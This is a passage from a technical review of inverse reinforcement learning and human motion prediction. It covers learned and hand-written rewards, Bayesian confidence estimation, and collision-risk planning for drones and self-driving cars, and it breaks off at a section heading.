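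Because the method ignores distant alternatives, it doesn't require the demonstrator to have found the best route overall. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poor route. In a simulated navigation task with demonstrations of that kind, their method learned the correct behaviour, while the earlier maximum-entropy method did not, no matter how many examples it was given. But when people have compared distant alternatives, the method learns nothing from the ones they rejected. It also needs features that change smoothly.

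People were also recorded driving in a simulator in three styles. The learned rewards reproduced the aggressive style closely, with an average speed of 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h in recordings kept back for testing. They were less accurate for tailgating, where the simulated driver averaged 97.5 km/h and the human 115.3 km/h.

Another approach is to replace Z with a sum over a sample of plausible trajectories. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) first generates paths that avoid collisions, then smooths them into curves a car could follow, and then adds a range of speeds to each. Where two cars meet, the method generates separate sets of speeds for yielding and for going first. It then resamples the trajectories so that they spread evenly over the possible feature values, which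 addresses the near-duplicates problem that Bobu's group raised. The method generates the samples only once, and each learning step reweights them.

They compared four methods on recorded drives through roundabouts, some with the car driving freely and some with it merging in front of or behind another car. The errors below are in metres:

| Way of handling Z | Free driving | Free driving, new site | Merging | Merging, new site | Training time, free driving |
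|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled trajectories | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 6 minutes |
| Local quadratic | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 60 minutes |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 30 hours |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 | 40 minutes |

Sampling was the most accurate method in every column and by far the fastest. In free driving at the original site, it beat the local quadratic method by only 2 cm, so its speed is the stronger argument for it there. The errors are small partly because the model considers only trajectories with the same start and goal conditions as the recorded one, whereas a robot on the road has to guess where the other car is going. The resampling step helped less clearly than the rest. It raised the probability of the real trajectories in both settings but slightly increased the average error for merging.

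Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) studied arm reaching in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They fitted weights on seven candidate costs and let the weights change during the reach, which reduced the error in reconstructing people's movements by an average of 27 per cent compared with the baseline. Their algorithm also converged orders of magnitude faster than "bilevel" methods, which solve a complete planning problem for every set of weights they try, as Mombaur's group did for walkers.

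A single set of time-varying weights accurately predicted reaches for different people and postures, and Mehrdad and colleagues take this as support for one optimality principle behind all such movements. The result is useful in practice because a robot could apply those weights to a stranger. The theoretical conclusion is less secure, because time-varying weights can fit more shapes of movement than fixed weights can, whether or not anyone is optimising. De Rugy's objection to testing optimality on the data used to infer the cost function also applies here.

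### Training a neural reward

Features appear in the maximum-entropy gradient only because the reward is a weighted sum, whose derivative with respect to each weight is the corresponding feature. If the reward is a neural network instead, the gradient for each parameter θ is the average of ∂R/∂θ over the demonstrations minus its average over the model's own trajectories. Backpropagation computes these derivatives. A computer can calculate the second average exactly on a small grid, but not for a robot arm with unknown dynamics. For the arm, the average has to be estimated from samples, which are difficult to choose in advance because nobody yet knows which movements the reward will favour.

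Guided cost learning, the method with which Finn and colleagues taught a robot to pour almonds, chooses its samples as it goes along:

1. The robot makes several movements with its current controller.
2. The computer adjusts the network so that the demonstrations cost less and the sampled movements cost more.
3. It then improves the controller a little, by the standard of the new cost.
4. The cycle repeats, with the new samples added to the old.

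As the controller improves, its movements become harder to tell from the demonstrations, so the network has to learn finer distinctions.

The samples come from the controller, not the model, so the computer has to correct for the difference. Suppose the controller in the station hall takes path A eight times in ten, and paths B and C once each. With zero reward, the model's average closeness should be 1.0, but the average over the samples is 1.7. Dividing each sample's weight by the controller's probability of producing it brings the average back to 1.0. Finn and colleagues show that without this correction, which some earlier researchers had suggested leaving out, the method fails to recover good cost functions.

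Adapting the samples greatly improved performance on the real robot. A method that drew all its samples from a fixed distribution never placed the plate in the rack, and it poured the almonds successfully 10 per cent of the time, compared with 84.7 per cent for guided cost learning. But the adapted samples gather around the demonstrations, so the learned cost tends to be reliable only near them. This helps explain why the pouring robot did so much worse when it reused its cost unchanged.

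The roundabout results show the same weakness. Guided cost learning had by far the largest errors there, and its average error in free driving reached 46.7 m at a new site. Wu and colleagues suggest that their training sets were too small and noisy for the method. It had only 80 free drives to learn from and no hand-chosen features.

Far more data is available on route choice than on how strangers step around each other in a corridor. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a project at Google Maps that fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The survey calls it the largest known published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

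### Keeping many rewards in play

All of these methods produce a single reward function. *Bayesian* inverse reinforcement learning produces a probability for every candidate:

P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | θ) × P(θ)

This is the same rule that Baker's observers used to infer goals, applied here to rewards. The last factor is called the *prior*, and the result is called the *posterior*. A reasonable prior assigns low probability to very large weights, so it also solves the problem of the walker who might not have taken path C.

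In the station hall, the curvature of the log-likelihood roughly indicates how wide the posterior would be with a nearly flat prior. The standard error is about 1.4 for θ₁ and 2.1 for θ₂, so either weight could easily be a third higher or lower than the best fit. The two errors are positively correlated, however, so the ratio θ₂/θ₁ is 1.39 with a standard error of only 0.18. Ten walkers are enough to show roughly how people trade time against closeness, but they leave a lot of doubt about how consistently people do so. A robot that used only the best fit would ignore this doubt and could be too confident about where the next person will walk.

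The obstacle has been computation. The first Bayesian method, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir published in 2007, draws thousands of candidate rewards at random and has to solve a planning problem over and over to test them. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by learning Q-values first and deducing the reward from them. Getting from rewards to Q-values means planning the whole future, but the reverse takes one line:

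R(x, u) = Q(x, u) − γ · E[ max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) ]

When the walker in the drone example is 4 m from her goal, a 1 m step forward has a Q-value of −4. The best Q-value at her next position is −3. With γ = 1, the reward for the step is −4 − (−3) = −1, which is the negative of the distance she walked in metres.

QVIRL trains a neural network to give a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, along with the correlations between them. The method is variational, meaning that it adjusts a simple distribution, here a Gaussian, until it is as close as possible to the true posterior. This takes much less computation than drawing random samples. QVIRL calculates the probability of the demonstrations by averaging the noisily rational formula over the uncertain Q-values.

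The first test used 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations on each. A well-calibrated method's 90 per cent intervals should contain the true reward 90 per cent of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it for 90.1 per cent of squares, and those of AVRIL, an earlier variational method, for 52.1 per cent. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, policies based on QVIRL's average reward scored 70.8, AVRIL's scored −22.2, and those of a slow sampling method used as the reference scored 75.4.

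Bajgar and colleagues then tested QVIRL on larger problems. In a simulated moon landing and a simulated motorway, it reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than other methods, though they caught up when given more. On two Atari video games, learning directly from pixels, it scored about as well as IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives no uncertainty estimates. QVIRL scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn. It was much better at assigning probabilities to the expert's moves in games it had not seen, with an average log-likelihood of −2.1 at Pong against −12.4. That measure is more relevant to predicting people, because a planner needs the probability of each movement.

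In the grid and Atari tests, the experts were programs that chose their actions by the same noisily rational formula that QVIRL assumes. These tests therefore show that the inference works when the model of the demonstrator is right. Its intervals may be less reliable for people who depart from that model.

The posterior can also show which further demonstrations would be most informative. In the moon-landing task, QVIRL learned substantially faster when it chose the starting points of new demonstrations than when they were random. A designer could do something similar in a laboratory by asking volunteers to walk between the places where the reward is least certain, but a drone that meets a stranger can learn only from what she happens to do.

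## When can designers write the reward by hand?

The drone's designers recorded no demonstrations and instead assumed that people walk to a goal by the shortest path. This approach suits a robot that will meet strangers in a place where nobody has collected data, provided its designers can guess where people are likely to go.

Current systems use rewards that are only slightly richer. For shoppers in a grocery store, Lu and colleagues penalise distance from the goal and effort:

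Q(z, u; g) = −‖z − g‖² − ‖u‖²

Here z is the shopper's position, u is her velocity and g is the location of an item she may want. The formula makes sense only if z is her position after the action. If z were her position before it, the first term would be the same for every action and would not affect the probabilities, so the modelled shopper would prefer to stand still wherever her goal was.

Squaring the distances also makes her slow down and become less decisive as she nears the goal. Suppose she is d metres from the goal and each step lasts half a second, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Walking straight towards the goal at speed v has a Q-value of −(d − v/2)² − v², which is highest when v = 0.4d. She therefore prefers to walk at 1.6 m/s when she is 4 m away and at 0.4 m/s when she is 1 m away. At β = 0.5 and a speed of 1 m/s, she is 55 times as likely to walk towards the goal as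 away from it at 4 m, but only 2.7 times as likely at 1 m. In the drone's model, this ratio is the same at any distance. Shoppers plausibly slow down near a shelf, but the designers may not have intended the indecision.

In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, where the reward is progress minus λ times effort, the right λ depends on the time step Δt. A command of size a, aimed straight at the goal, earns (Δt − λ)a, so the modelled user prefers moving to letting go of the joystick only if λ is below Δt. The system runs at 30 cycles per second, so if a step lasts one cycle, λ must be below 1/30. The paper gives no value for λ or β, but mentions that designers could learn such parameters from demonstrations.

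### What the designers still have to supply

To turn a reward like this into a forecast, designers also need a list of goals, a set of actions, a model of the person's dynamics and a range of values for β.

The list of goals is the most important of these. Lu and colleagues gave their robot 21 possible goals in one experiment and 8 in another, all equally likely at the start. If a person's real goal is missing from the list, the robot can become confident in the wrong one. Suppose the earlier walker, with one door 4 m ahead of her and another 4 m to her left, is really going to a vending machine on her right that is not on the list. At β = 1, a step to the right has a probability of 0.18 if she wants the door ahead and 0.08 if she wants the door on the left. After one such step, the robot's probability for the door ahead rises from 50 to 71 per cent. After two it is 82 per cent, although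 she is walking away from both doors. Letting β vary limits this overconfidence, because her steps are more probable under a low β than under a high one.

The set of actions can matter as much as the reward. Lu and colleagues' formula would have a shopper 9 m from her goal move at 3.6 m/s, so only the top speed among the 96 possible actions stops her from running. When several people were in the room, the forecasts covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious. To fix this, the researchers manually gave fast movements a very large negative Q-value when the camera detected that someone was standing still, which made the probability of those movements practically zero. They also reset the robot's beliefs about a person whenever she left a goal.

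For the dynamics, both the drone's designers and Lu and colleagues treat a walker as a point that can change direction instantly. This is crude, but it lets the robot work out the walker's action from two successive positions, which are all it can observe. Lu and colleagues require any replacement model to have this property, which control engineers call differential flatness.

Fisac and colleagues found that about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, were enough. The lowest value limits how far the robot can discount its own model. In the grocery example, the lowest value is 0.1, at which the robot still predicts that a shopper 4 m from her goal is 2.2 times as likely to walk towards it at 1 m/s as away from it.

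Neither reward for walkers accounts for obstacles. Both measure distance in a straight line, and Lu and colleagues report that their forecasts occasionally passed through obstacles. Designers could instead use the length of the shortest walkable path, which a computer would need to calculate only once per goal if the furniture stays in place.

### Why designers accept these limits

A hand-written reward needs no training data. In a new shop, the designers can start with a floor plan and a list of shelves. To learn a reward, they would first have to record shoppers.

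The computation is also simple, because each Q-value takes a line of arithmetic, whereas a learned reward usually requires the computer to solve a planning problem. With 21 goals, five values of β and 96 actions, an exact one-step forecast from one position covers 10,080 combinations, which is little work for a modern processor.

Finally, people can read the assumptions in a hand-written reward, which is hard to do with a neural network. Anyone who knows some algebra can work out that the shopper dithers near the shelf or that λ is too large for the time step.

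These advantages are greatest when one consideration dominates, as the destination does for someone crossing a room. The drone's reward has no weights to set, and Lu and colleagues give their two terms equal weight. A driver's reward must balance speed against comfort, lane position and the distance to other cars, and it is much harder to guess how much of one she would give up for another.

### Choosing the features and learning the weights

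Designers of driving models therefore often fit the weights to data. Several research groups have tested whether this works better than having an expert tune them by hand.

*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) used a reward with 12 features and recordings of a person driving a prototype car through scenes without moving traffic. At each moment, the planner compared about 4,000 possible trajectories, and the researchers measured how far the one with the highest reward was from the path the person drove. Learning reduced the average distance by 22 per cent on straight test roads and 4 per cent on curvy ones when it started from an expert's weights, and by 73 and 43 per cent when it started from random weights.

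The comparison with the expert was somewhat unfair. The expert had tuned one set of weights for driving in general, while the algorithm learned a separate set for each type of road. That advantage alone could account for a gain of 4 per cent.

*Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022) describes a similar test in city traffic. These are the weights in the cost function before and after learning:

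| Cost term | Hand-tuned | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.1 | 0.055 |
| Acceleration | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Jerk | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Steering angle | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| Rate of steering | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Position relative to route | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Heading relative to route | 5 | 3.23 |

The researchers fixed the weights for traffic lights and safety at 10 because they regarded these as constraints. With the learned weights, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell from 1.834 m to 1.583 m, or 14 per cent. When the planner drove a simulated car through 100 recorded scenes, the number of scenes in which the car crashed or left its route fell from 13 to 5. The other road users followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car. With so few scenes, the size of the improvement in safety is uncertain.

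Every learned weight is within a factor of two of its hand-tuned value, so the manual tuning was already close. The path from which the planner started its search mattered more. When the researchers replaced the learned starting path with a fixed guess, the error rose to 2.672 m. They also warn that the learned weights, which partly reflect the scales of the cost terms, may not work in other planners.

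Later that year, the same group's *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested a reward with seven hand-picked features on 2,246 city scenes. The planner scored 10 to 30 candidate trajectories in each scene. With weights learned by the maximum-entropy method, the three highest-scoring trajectories included the one that matched the human driver's choice in 69.9 per cent of scenes. The maximum-margin method did almost as well. A neural network that scored the same candidates reached 68.6 per cent, so the weighted sum of hand-picked features was no less accurate here. Huang and colleagues also found that learned weights imitated people better than manually tuned ones, but they present that comparison only as a chart.

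All three studies aimed to make a car drive as a person would, so they are only indirectly relevant to predicting other people. The planner was given its own car's route. A robot predicting someone else's car has to infer the route, and better weights on comfort and speed will not help much if it infers the wrong one.

There is more direct evidence for reaching. Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, used motion capture to record pairs of people doing an assembly task in a shared workspace. The researchers chose features for the smoothness of each reach and the distances between the two people, then learned the weights. Designers specify only the region that the hand must reach, and the model works out the arm's final posture. In most cases, the learned cost function predicted people's reaches better than the alternatives, which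 included manually tuned cost functions. It also did better when a person shared the workspace with a robot. Mainprice and colleagues claim only to have a practical model for prediction, not to have found the cost that people really minimise.

### Language models as designers

Designers need general knowledge about people to choose features and list goals. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have learned such knowledge from text, and researchers have begun to use them for parts of the designer's job.

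Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist choice modelling?*, asked several language models to propose utility functions for logit models, the kind McFadden used to forecast train journeys. The researchers then estimated the weights from data and judged the results on fit, plausibility and complexity. Proprietary models produced sound utility functions, particularly when the prompt led them through the reasoning step by step. The open-weight models, such as Llama and Gemma, struggled. This is the mixed approach again, with a language model choosing the features, but it concerns choices between listed options rather than continuous movement.

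Other researchers use language models to list the goals. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a language model reads a description of the scene and proposes what she may want to do, such as open the oven. The system samples many proposals and groups those that mean the same thing. It stops sampling when the share of proposals that occurred only once drops to 5 per cent, which suggests that further sampling would find few new goals. A goal's initial probability depends on how often the language model proposed it.

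The designers still write the choice rule by hand. The probability of a joystick movement, given a goal, is proportional to exp(β(s + 1)), where s measures how well the movement's direction matches the action the robot would take to achieve that goal. The value of s runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. If the person's movements point away from the actions that every listed goal requires, the robot stops helping and the language model proposes new goals. This test would detect a problem with the walker heading for the vending machine on her second step, when she is moving away from both doors.

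In a study with 12 participants, Fu and colleagues' system inferred people's goals more accurately than an earlier system that committed to a single guess. Eleven participants preferred the new system to the three alternatives. People completed the tasks about as quickly and as often as without assistance, but spent less time steering. All the tasks took place on a tabletop, where the visible objects suggest most of the plausible goals. A language model has much less information about the goal of a person crossing a station hall.

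*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to cooking. A language model proposes dishes that fit what the person has said and done so far, and adds or drops dishes as she continues. If the robot is still uncertain, it can ask her a question. The system made significantly fewer mistakes than versions that used only words or only actions.

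A language model can also replace the formula for the choice rule. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), it generates hypotheses about a person's preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. But designers then lose the readable assumptions that were a main reason for writing the reward by hand.

None of these systems uses a language model to write a reward function for how people walk or drive. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use one to write coded reward functions that explain expert demonstrations, but they tested the method on simulated robots, a grid world and phone tasks. *TrajEvo* (2025) uses a language model to write and improve rules for forecasting pedestrian motion, but the rules contain no reward. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses one to write programs that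 reproduce observed behaviour directly, on the grounds that everyday decisions may not maximise a reward.

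## How does a robot plan around the predicted person?

The noisily rational formula gives the probability of a person's next step. To fly past her, a drone also needs a forecast of where she might be several steps from now and a rule for deciding which paths are safe enough. Throughout its flight, Fisac and colleagues' drone repeatedly observes the walker's latest step, updates its estimates of where she is going and how well its model describes her, and forecasts her position at a series of future moments. After each forecast, it searches for a path on which the estimated probability of a collision is at most 1 per cent.

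The forecast still assumes that she ignores the drone, an assumption that Fisac and colleagues consider realistic for small drones meant to keep out of people's way. The drone benefits if she steps aside, but its plan does not depend on her doing so.

### Estimating how far to trust the model

Fisac and colleagues' main idea is to treat β as the drone's confidence in its model and re-estimate it after every step. The estimate is high while the person moves as the model predicts and low when she does not, for instance because she is avoiding a coffee spill. The drone could try to correct the reward function instead, but a few seconds of walking provide little data for that, so it would risk overfitting. β is easier to estimate from so little data because it is a single number.

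The estimate comes from Bayes' rule:

b′(β) = P(u | x; β, θ) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β̂, θ) b(β̂)

Here b(β) is the probability of a value of β before the step u, b′(β) is its probability afterwards, and the sum covers all the candidate values β̂. A value gains probability if it made the observed step more likely than the other values did.

Suppose the drone considers only β = 0.05 and β = 10, and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. The walker, 4 m from her goal, steps to the left. That step had a probability of 0.25 under the low value and about 0.00001 under the high one, so the probability of β = 10 falls to about 0.00005. A forward step would have raised it only to 0.79, because that step also had a probability of 0.26 under the low value. Each forward step multiplies the odds on β = 10 by about 3.8, so the drone would have to see eight of them before β = 10 became the more likely value.

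A drone that followed this rule strictly would stay cautious long after she had passed the spill. Fisac and colleagues therefore let old observations fade. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, a dissertation that covers the same project at greater length, gives the details. Before each update, the drone allows a small probability ε that β has changed and mixes its current estimate with the one it started from:

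b(β) ← (1 − ε) b(β) + ε b₀(β)

With ε = 0.1, the probability of β = 10 recovers to 0.17, 0.49 and 0.78 over the three forward steps that follow the sidestep.

The drone can infer her goal at the same time by keeping a probability for every combination of goal and β. Suppose there is a second door 4 m to her left, and all four combinations start out equally likely. A forward step raises the probability of the door ahead from 50 to 84 per cent, and that of β = 10 from 50 to 66 per cent. If she steps right instead, towards the vending machine that is missing from the list, the probability of β = 10 drops almost to zero and that of the door ahead rises only to 51 per cent, so the drone still can't tell where she is going. With β fixed at 1, the same step raised the probability of the door ahead to 71 per cent.

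### From the next step to a map of risk

To look further ahead, the drone starts from her present position and applies the formula repeatedly. The probability that she is at x′ one step later adds up all the ways of getting there:

P(x′ at time τ + 1) = Σ P(u | x; β, θ) · P(x at time τ)

The sum covers every position x and action u that lead to x′. This gives an *occupancy map* for each future moment, a grid where each square holds the probability that she will be there. The drone makes these maps for each value of β and averages them, giving more weight to the more probable values.

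Suppose it wants to be at a spot 1 m ahead of the walker and 1 m to her right in two seconds' time, and she takes one step per second. If β is 10, the chance of her being there is about 0.002 per cent. If β is 0.05, it is 13 per cent. With one known goal and no fading of old observations, the drone's estimate depends on what it has seen so far:

| Observed so far | Probability that β = 10 | Chance that she is at the spot |
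|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 6.6% |
| One forward step | 0.79 | 2.7% |
| Two forward steps | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| One step to the left | 0.00005 | 13% |

With a limit of 1 per cent, the drone may use the spot only after seeing her take two steps towards her goal.

### Allowing for the drone's own errors

The drone may also stray from its planned path. Its planner treats it as a point that can change velocity instantly, but a real quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and draughts push it about. Fisac and colleagues handle this with FaSTrack, a method that calculates before the flight how far the drone can stray from any path the planner might choose.

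Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, describe the calculation as a pursuit-evasion game in which the planned point moves to escape, the drone chases it, and the wind hinders the drone as much as the designers' assumed limits allow. The *tracking-error bound* is the largest gap that can open between the point and the drone when the drone chases as well as possible. Solving the game also produces the controller that keeps the drone within the bound. For this quadcopter the bound is a box, because the model treats its motion along each axis separately.

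During the flight, the planner adds the box to the 30 cm square that the drone must keep clear around the person. If the box were 20 cm wide, a person anywhere in a 50 cm square centred on the drone's planned position could be in a collision. The planner sums the predicted probability that the person is inside that square. If the total exceeds 1 per cent, it rejects every path that passes through that position at that moment. It then looks for a short, quick path among those that remain.

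The tracking-error bound holds even in the worst case, if the model of the drone is accurate and the wind stays within the assumed limits. The 1 per cent figure has no similar guarantee, because its accuracy depends on how accurate the forecast of the person is.

### The risk of a whole path

Safety depends on the chance of a collision at any time during the flight. Computing this exactly would require the drone to consider every route the person might take, and the number of routes grows exponentially with time. Fisac and colleagues instead use the largest collision probability at any single moment.

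The planner can understate the risk because it doesn't add together the chances of meeting the walker at different times. Suppose a path crosses the approach to one door after two seconds and the approach to another after five, with a 0.9 per cent chance of meeting her each time. If she can be heading for only one of the doors, the total chance is 1.8 per cent, but the planner records 0.9 per cent and accepts the path.

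Treating the moments as independent would instead overestimate the risk. If a drone hovered near someone for twenty time steps, with a 1 per cent risk at each, the total would be 18 per cent. If it checked twice as often during the same flight, the total would be 33 per cent. As Bajcsy points out, the estimate approaches 100 per cent as the time steps shrink, even though a person who is out of the way at one instant is very likely to be out of the way at the next.

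Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic, but reply that the drone keeps replanning, so it can leave a path that once looked safe if the estimated risk rises as the person approaches. Bajcsy adds that the single-moment probabilities are already somewhat too high, because they assume the worst tracking error. Both points are reasonable, but an operator still can't tell from them how much risk remains. Replanning helps only if the warning comes early enough for the drone to move away, and this drone flies at about a quarter of walking speed.

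The 2018 paper says its paths will be "collision-free with arbitrarily high probability". Bajcsy's dissertation is more cautious, conceding that the method cannot provide a strong safety certificate and that even a guarantee for one plan would not ensure that the drone could find a safe plan later.

Low confidence doesn't always make the drone more careful, either. Bajcsy observes that the further ahead the drone predicts, the smaller the share of the walker's reachable positions that exceed the 1 per cent limit, because the probability spreads over a growing area. In the extreme case, the probability is spread evenly over the floor. A 50 cm square covers 1.9 per cent of the floor of the 3.66 m room, so the planner rejects every position. In a room twice as wide, the square covers 0.5 per cent of the floor and the planner accepts every position, although the prediction is no more informative.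 Designers must therefore choose the limit to suit the space and how often the robot replans.

### Forty-eight walks

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people with a motion-capture system. They simulated a drone flying through the same space while the recordings played back. One version of the drone estimated β, another kept it at 0.05, and a third kept it at 10. The researchers measured how close each drone came to the person and how long it took to reach its destination.

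In the first setting, people walked straight to a goal the drone knew. All three versions did about equally well on both measures. Even the drone with β fixed at 0.05 lost little time, which Fisac and colleagues had not expected.

In the second setting, people had to walk around a coffee spill that the drone couldn't detect. The drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. Bajcsy's pictures show that the forecasts widened as a walker turned to avoid the spill but still leaned towards her known goal.

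In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the drone's list of goals. All three drones kept similar distances from the people, but the one that estimated β was several seconds faster.

These results support estimating β over fixing it at either extreme. They don't show that estimating β beats fixing it at a sensible value, such as 1, because Fisac and colleagues did not test one. The results for each setting come from only 16 walks, and the recorded people could not react to the drone. The drone with β fixed at 0.05 also came closer to people near the spill than the drone that estimated β, which is odd because low confidence is supposed to make the drone cautious. The paper doesn't explain this. The forecast may have spread the probability so thinly that positions near the person passed the 1 per cent test.

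The researchers also flew a real quadcopter, the very small Crazyflie, around a walking person. This showed that the system runs fast enough to use, but one demonstration gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

### More people and faster forecasts

Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues extended the system to several people and several robots. They forecast each person separately and combine the risks as if people moved independently:

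P(collision) ≈ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities of colliding with each of the N people. Three people who each pose a 0.4 per cent risk add up to 1.2 per cent, so the robot rejects a position that would have been acceptable near any one of them. The robots plan in a fixed order of priority, and each treats the paths of those before it as moving obstacles.

People affect one another's movements, and the researchers rely on β to account for this. In a test with two quadcopters and two volunteers, the volunteers had to walk around each other, which the model did not predict. The forecasts widened, one drone waited, and both continued once the volunteers had passed. In a simulation with five robots and ten pedestrians, every robot reached its goal safely. Forecasting two seconds ahead took about 0.15 seconds per person, so ten people would take about 1.5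 seconds one after another, though a computer can also make the forecasts in parallel.

Lu and colleagues made the forecasts much faster by sampling possible futures. Their program creates 8,192 simulated copies of the person, called particles, at her current position. It gives each particle a goal and a value of β, drawn from the robot's current estimates and fixed for the whole forecast. At every step, it samples an action for each particle from the noisily rational formula and moves the particle accordingly. The program then smooths the particles and places them on a grid, which gives a probability for each square. Because no particle depends on any other, a graphics processor can move them all at once.

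They timed a forecast of ten steps for one person, with ten goals, five values of β and 96 actions:

| Code and processor | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Python on a central processor | 2.493 s |
| Compiled code on a central processor | 0.229 s |
| Uncompiled code on a graphics processor | 3.253 s |
| Compiled code on a graphics processor | 0.008 s |

The last figure amounts to about 125 forecasts per second. The reported 300-fold speed-up compares it with ordinary Python. The graphics processor is about 29 times faster than compiled code on a central processor, which is still a large gain. The compiled code produces only several forecasts per second, while the graphics processor makes each forecast practically immediate.

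Lu and colleagues then tested the method on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room. With five people and 21 possible goals, the system updated its forecasts 11 times a second, and the robot averaged 0.7 m/s. With two people, eight goals and a different planner, the system updated them 45 times a second, and the robot reached 1.1 m/s. That is more than four times the top speed that Fisac and colleagues set for their drone in each direction.

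However, the safety rule was looser than in the 2018 experiment. The planner added a large penalty to positions where the probability of a collision was 10 per cent or more, ten times the 2018 limit. When one of the planners found no collision-free path in time, the robot kept to its previous path. The system had no bound on tracking error. Lu and colleagues report some near-misses, which they attribute to tracking inaccuracies and model mismatches. They suggest adding FaSTrack, which would account for the robot's deviations from its planned path but not for a wrong forecast of the person. Faster forecasts let a robot respond sooner to a surprise, but they do not make the model that produces them more accurate.

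### Using the model only to rule things out

Another group of methods relies less on exact probabilities. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) use the model only to discard very unlikely actions. They treat the remaining actions as equally possible and compute every position the person could reach with them. They also track how the robot's beliefs would change along the way, because those beliefs determine which actions they discard later.

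Bansal and colleagues' method helps when a person repeatedly does something to which the model assigns only a moderate probability. If each of five steps has a probability of 0.2, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.0003, and a planner with a 1 per cent limit may ignore it. Their method keeps the sequence because none of its steps is unlikely enough to discard.

In one example, the robot expects a person to walk to one of two goals, but she walks straight between them. A robot with an ordinary Bayesian forecast collides with her in simulation, while one using the new method goes around her. In tests with a real robot and a volunteer, the method also coped with an unlisted goal. But the Bayesian forecast in the simulation assumed a fixed amount of noise in her heading, so the comparison doesn't show that the new method is safer than one that estimates β. Designers have to choose the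 cut-off for unlikely actions, and if they set it too high, the forecast becomes too optimistic.

The same mathematics can show how long a robot needs to gain confidence in its model. Bansal and colleagues considered a robot that initially assigns a 90 per cent probability to a person moving at random and 10 per cent to her walking nearly straight. If she does walk nearly straight, the robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to raise the second probability to 90 per cent. The longer time applies if she keeps veering by 15 degrees, which is just within what the model allows. The walker in the drone's room can cross it in less than four seconds, so she could leave before the drone reaches that level of confidence.

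*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses confidence estimates in a safety monitor for self-driving cars. The monitor lets an ordinary planner drive, but takes over when the car is about to enter a situation where it could not be sure of avoiding a collision. A traditional monitor guards against anything the other driver could physically do, so it intervenes very often. This one guards only against manoeuvres that the model gives a probability above 0.1 per cent. When the other driver behaves unexpectedly, the estimate of β falls, more manoeuvres exceed that threshold, and the monitor becomes nearly as strict as the traditional one.

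In simulated roundabout merges, this monitor intervened about a fifth as often as the traditional one when the other driver followed the model, and about as often when the driver was distracted and did not follow it. There were no collisions in either case. Without the confidence estimate, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25 per cent of merges. Although the drivers were simulated, this is stronger evidence for estimating confidence than the drone experiment, because it isolates the effect of the estimate.

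Unlike the drone's model, Tian and colleagues' model predicts that drivers will respond to the robot car. They also tested a version that estimated β but assumed that the other driver would ignore the car. That version could not explain why the simulated drivers were making room, so its confidence stayed low. The car never collided with them, but its monitor intervened about as often as the traditional one and kept it out of gaps that the drivers were opening for it.

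## What changes when the person reacts to the robot?

A robot car whose planner assumes that other drivers will ignore it, as in Tian and colleagues' last test, may never merge. For example, the car might need a 35 m gap to enter a lane where the cars are 25 m apart. A planner that treats those cars as moving obstacles never forecasts a large enough gap, so in steady traffic the robot waits forever. A more accurate forecast of the same kind would not help, because the cars would stay 25 m apart if nobody tried to merge. Human drivers merge because someone makes room once they start to move over.

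Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes the freezing robot problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Too much caution can also be dangerous on the road. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, cite an analysis of Californian crashes involving self-driving cars. In 57 per cent of them, a human driver hit the self-driving car from behind, often because the car did something the driver had not anticipated.

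### Planning through the other driver's response

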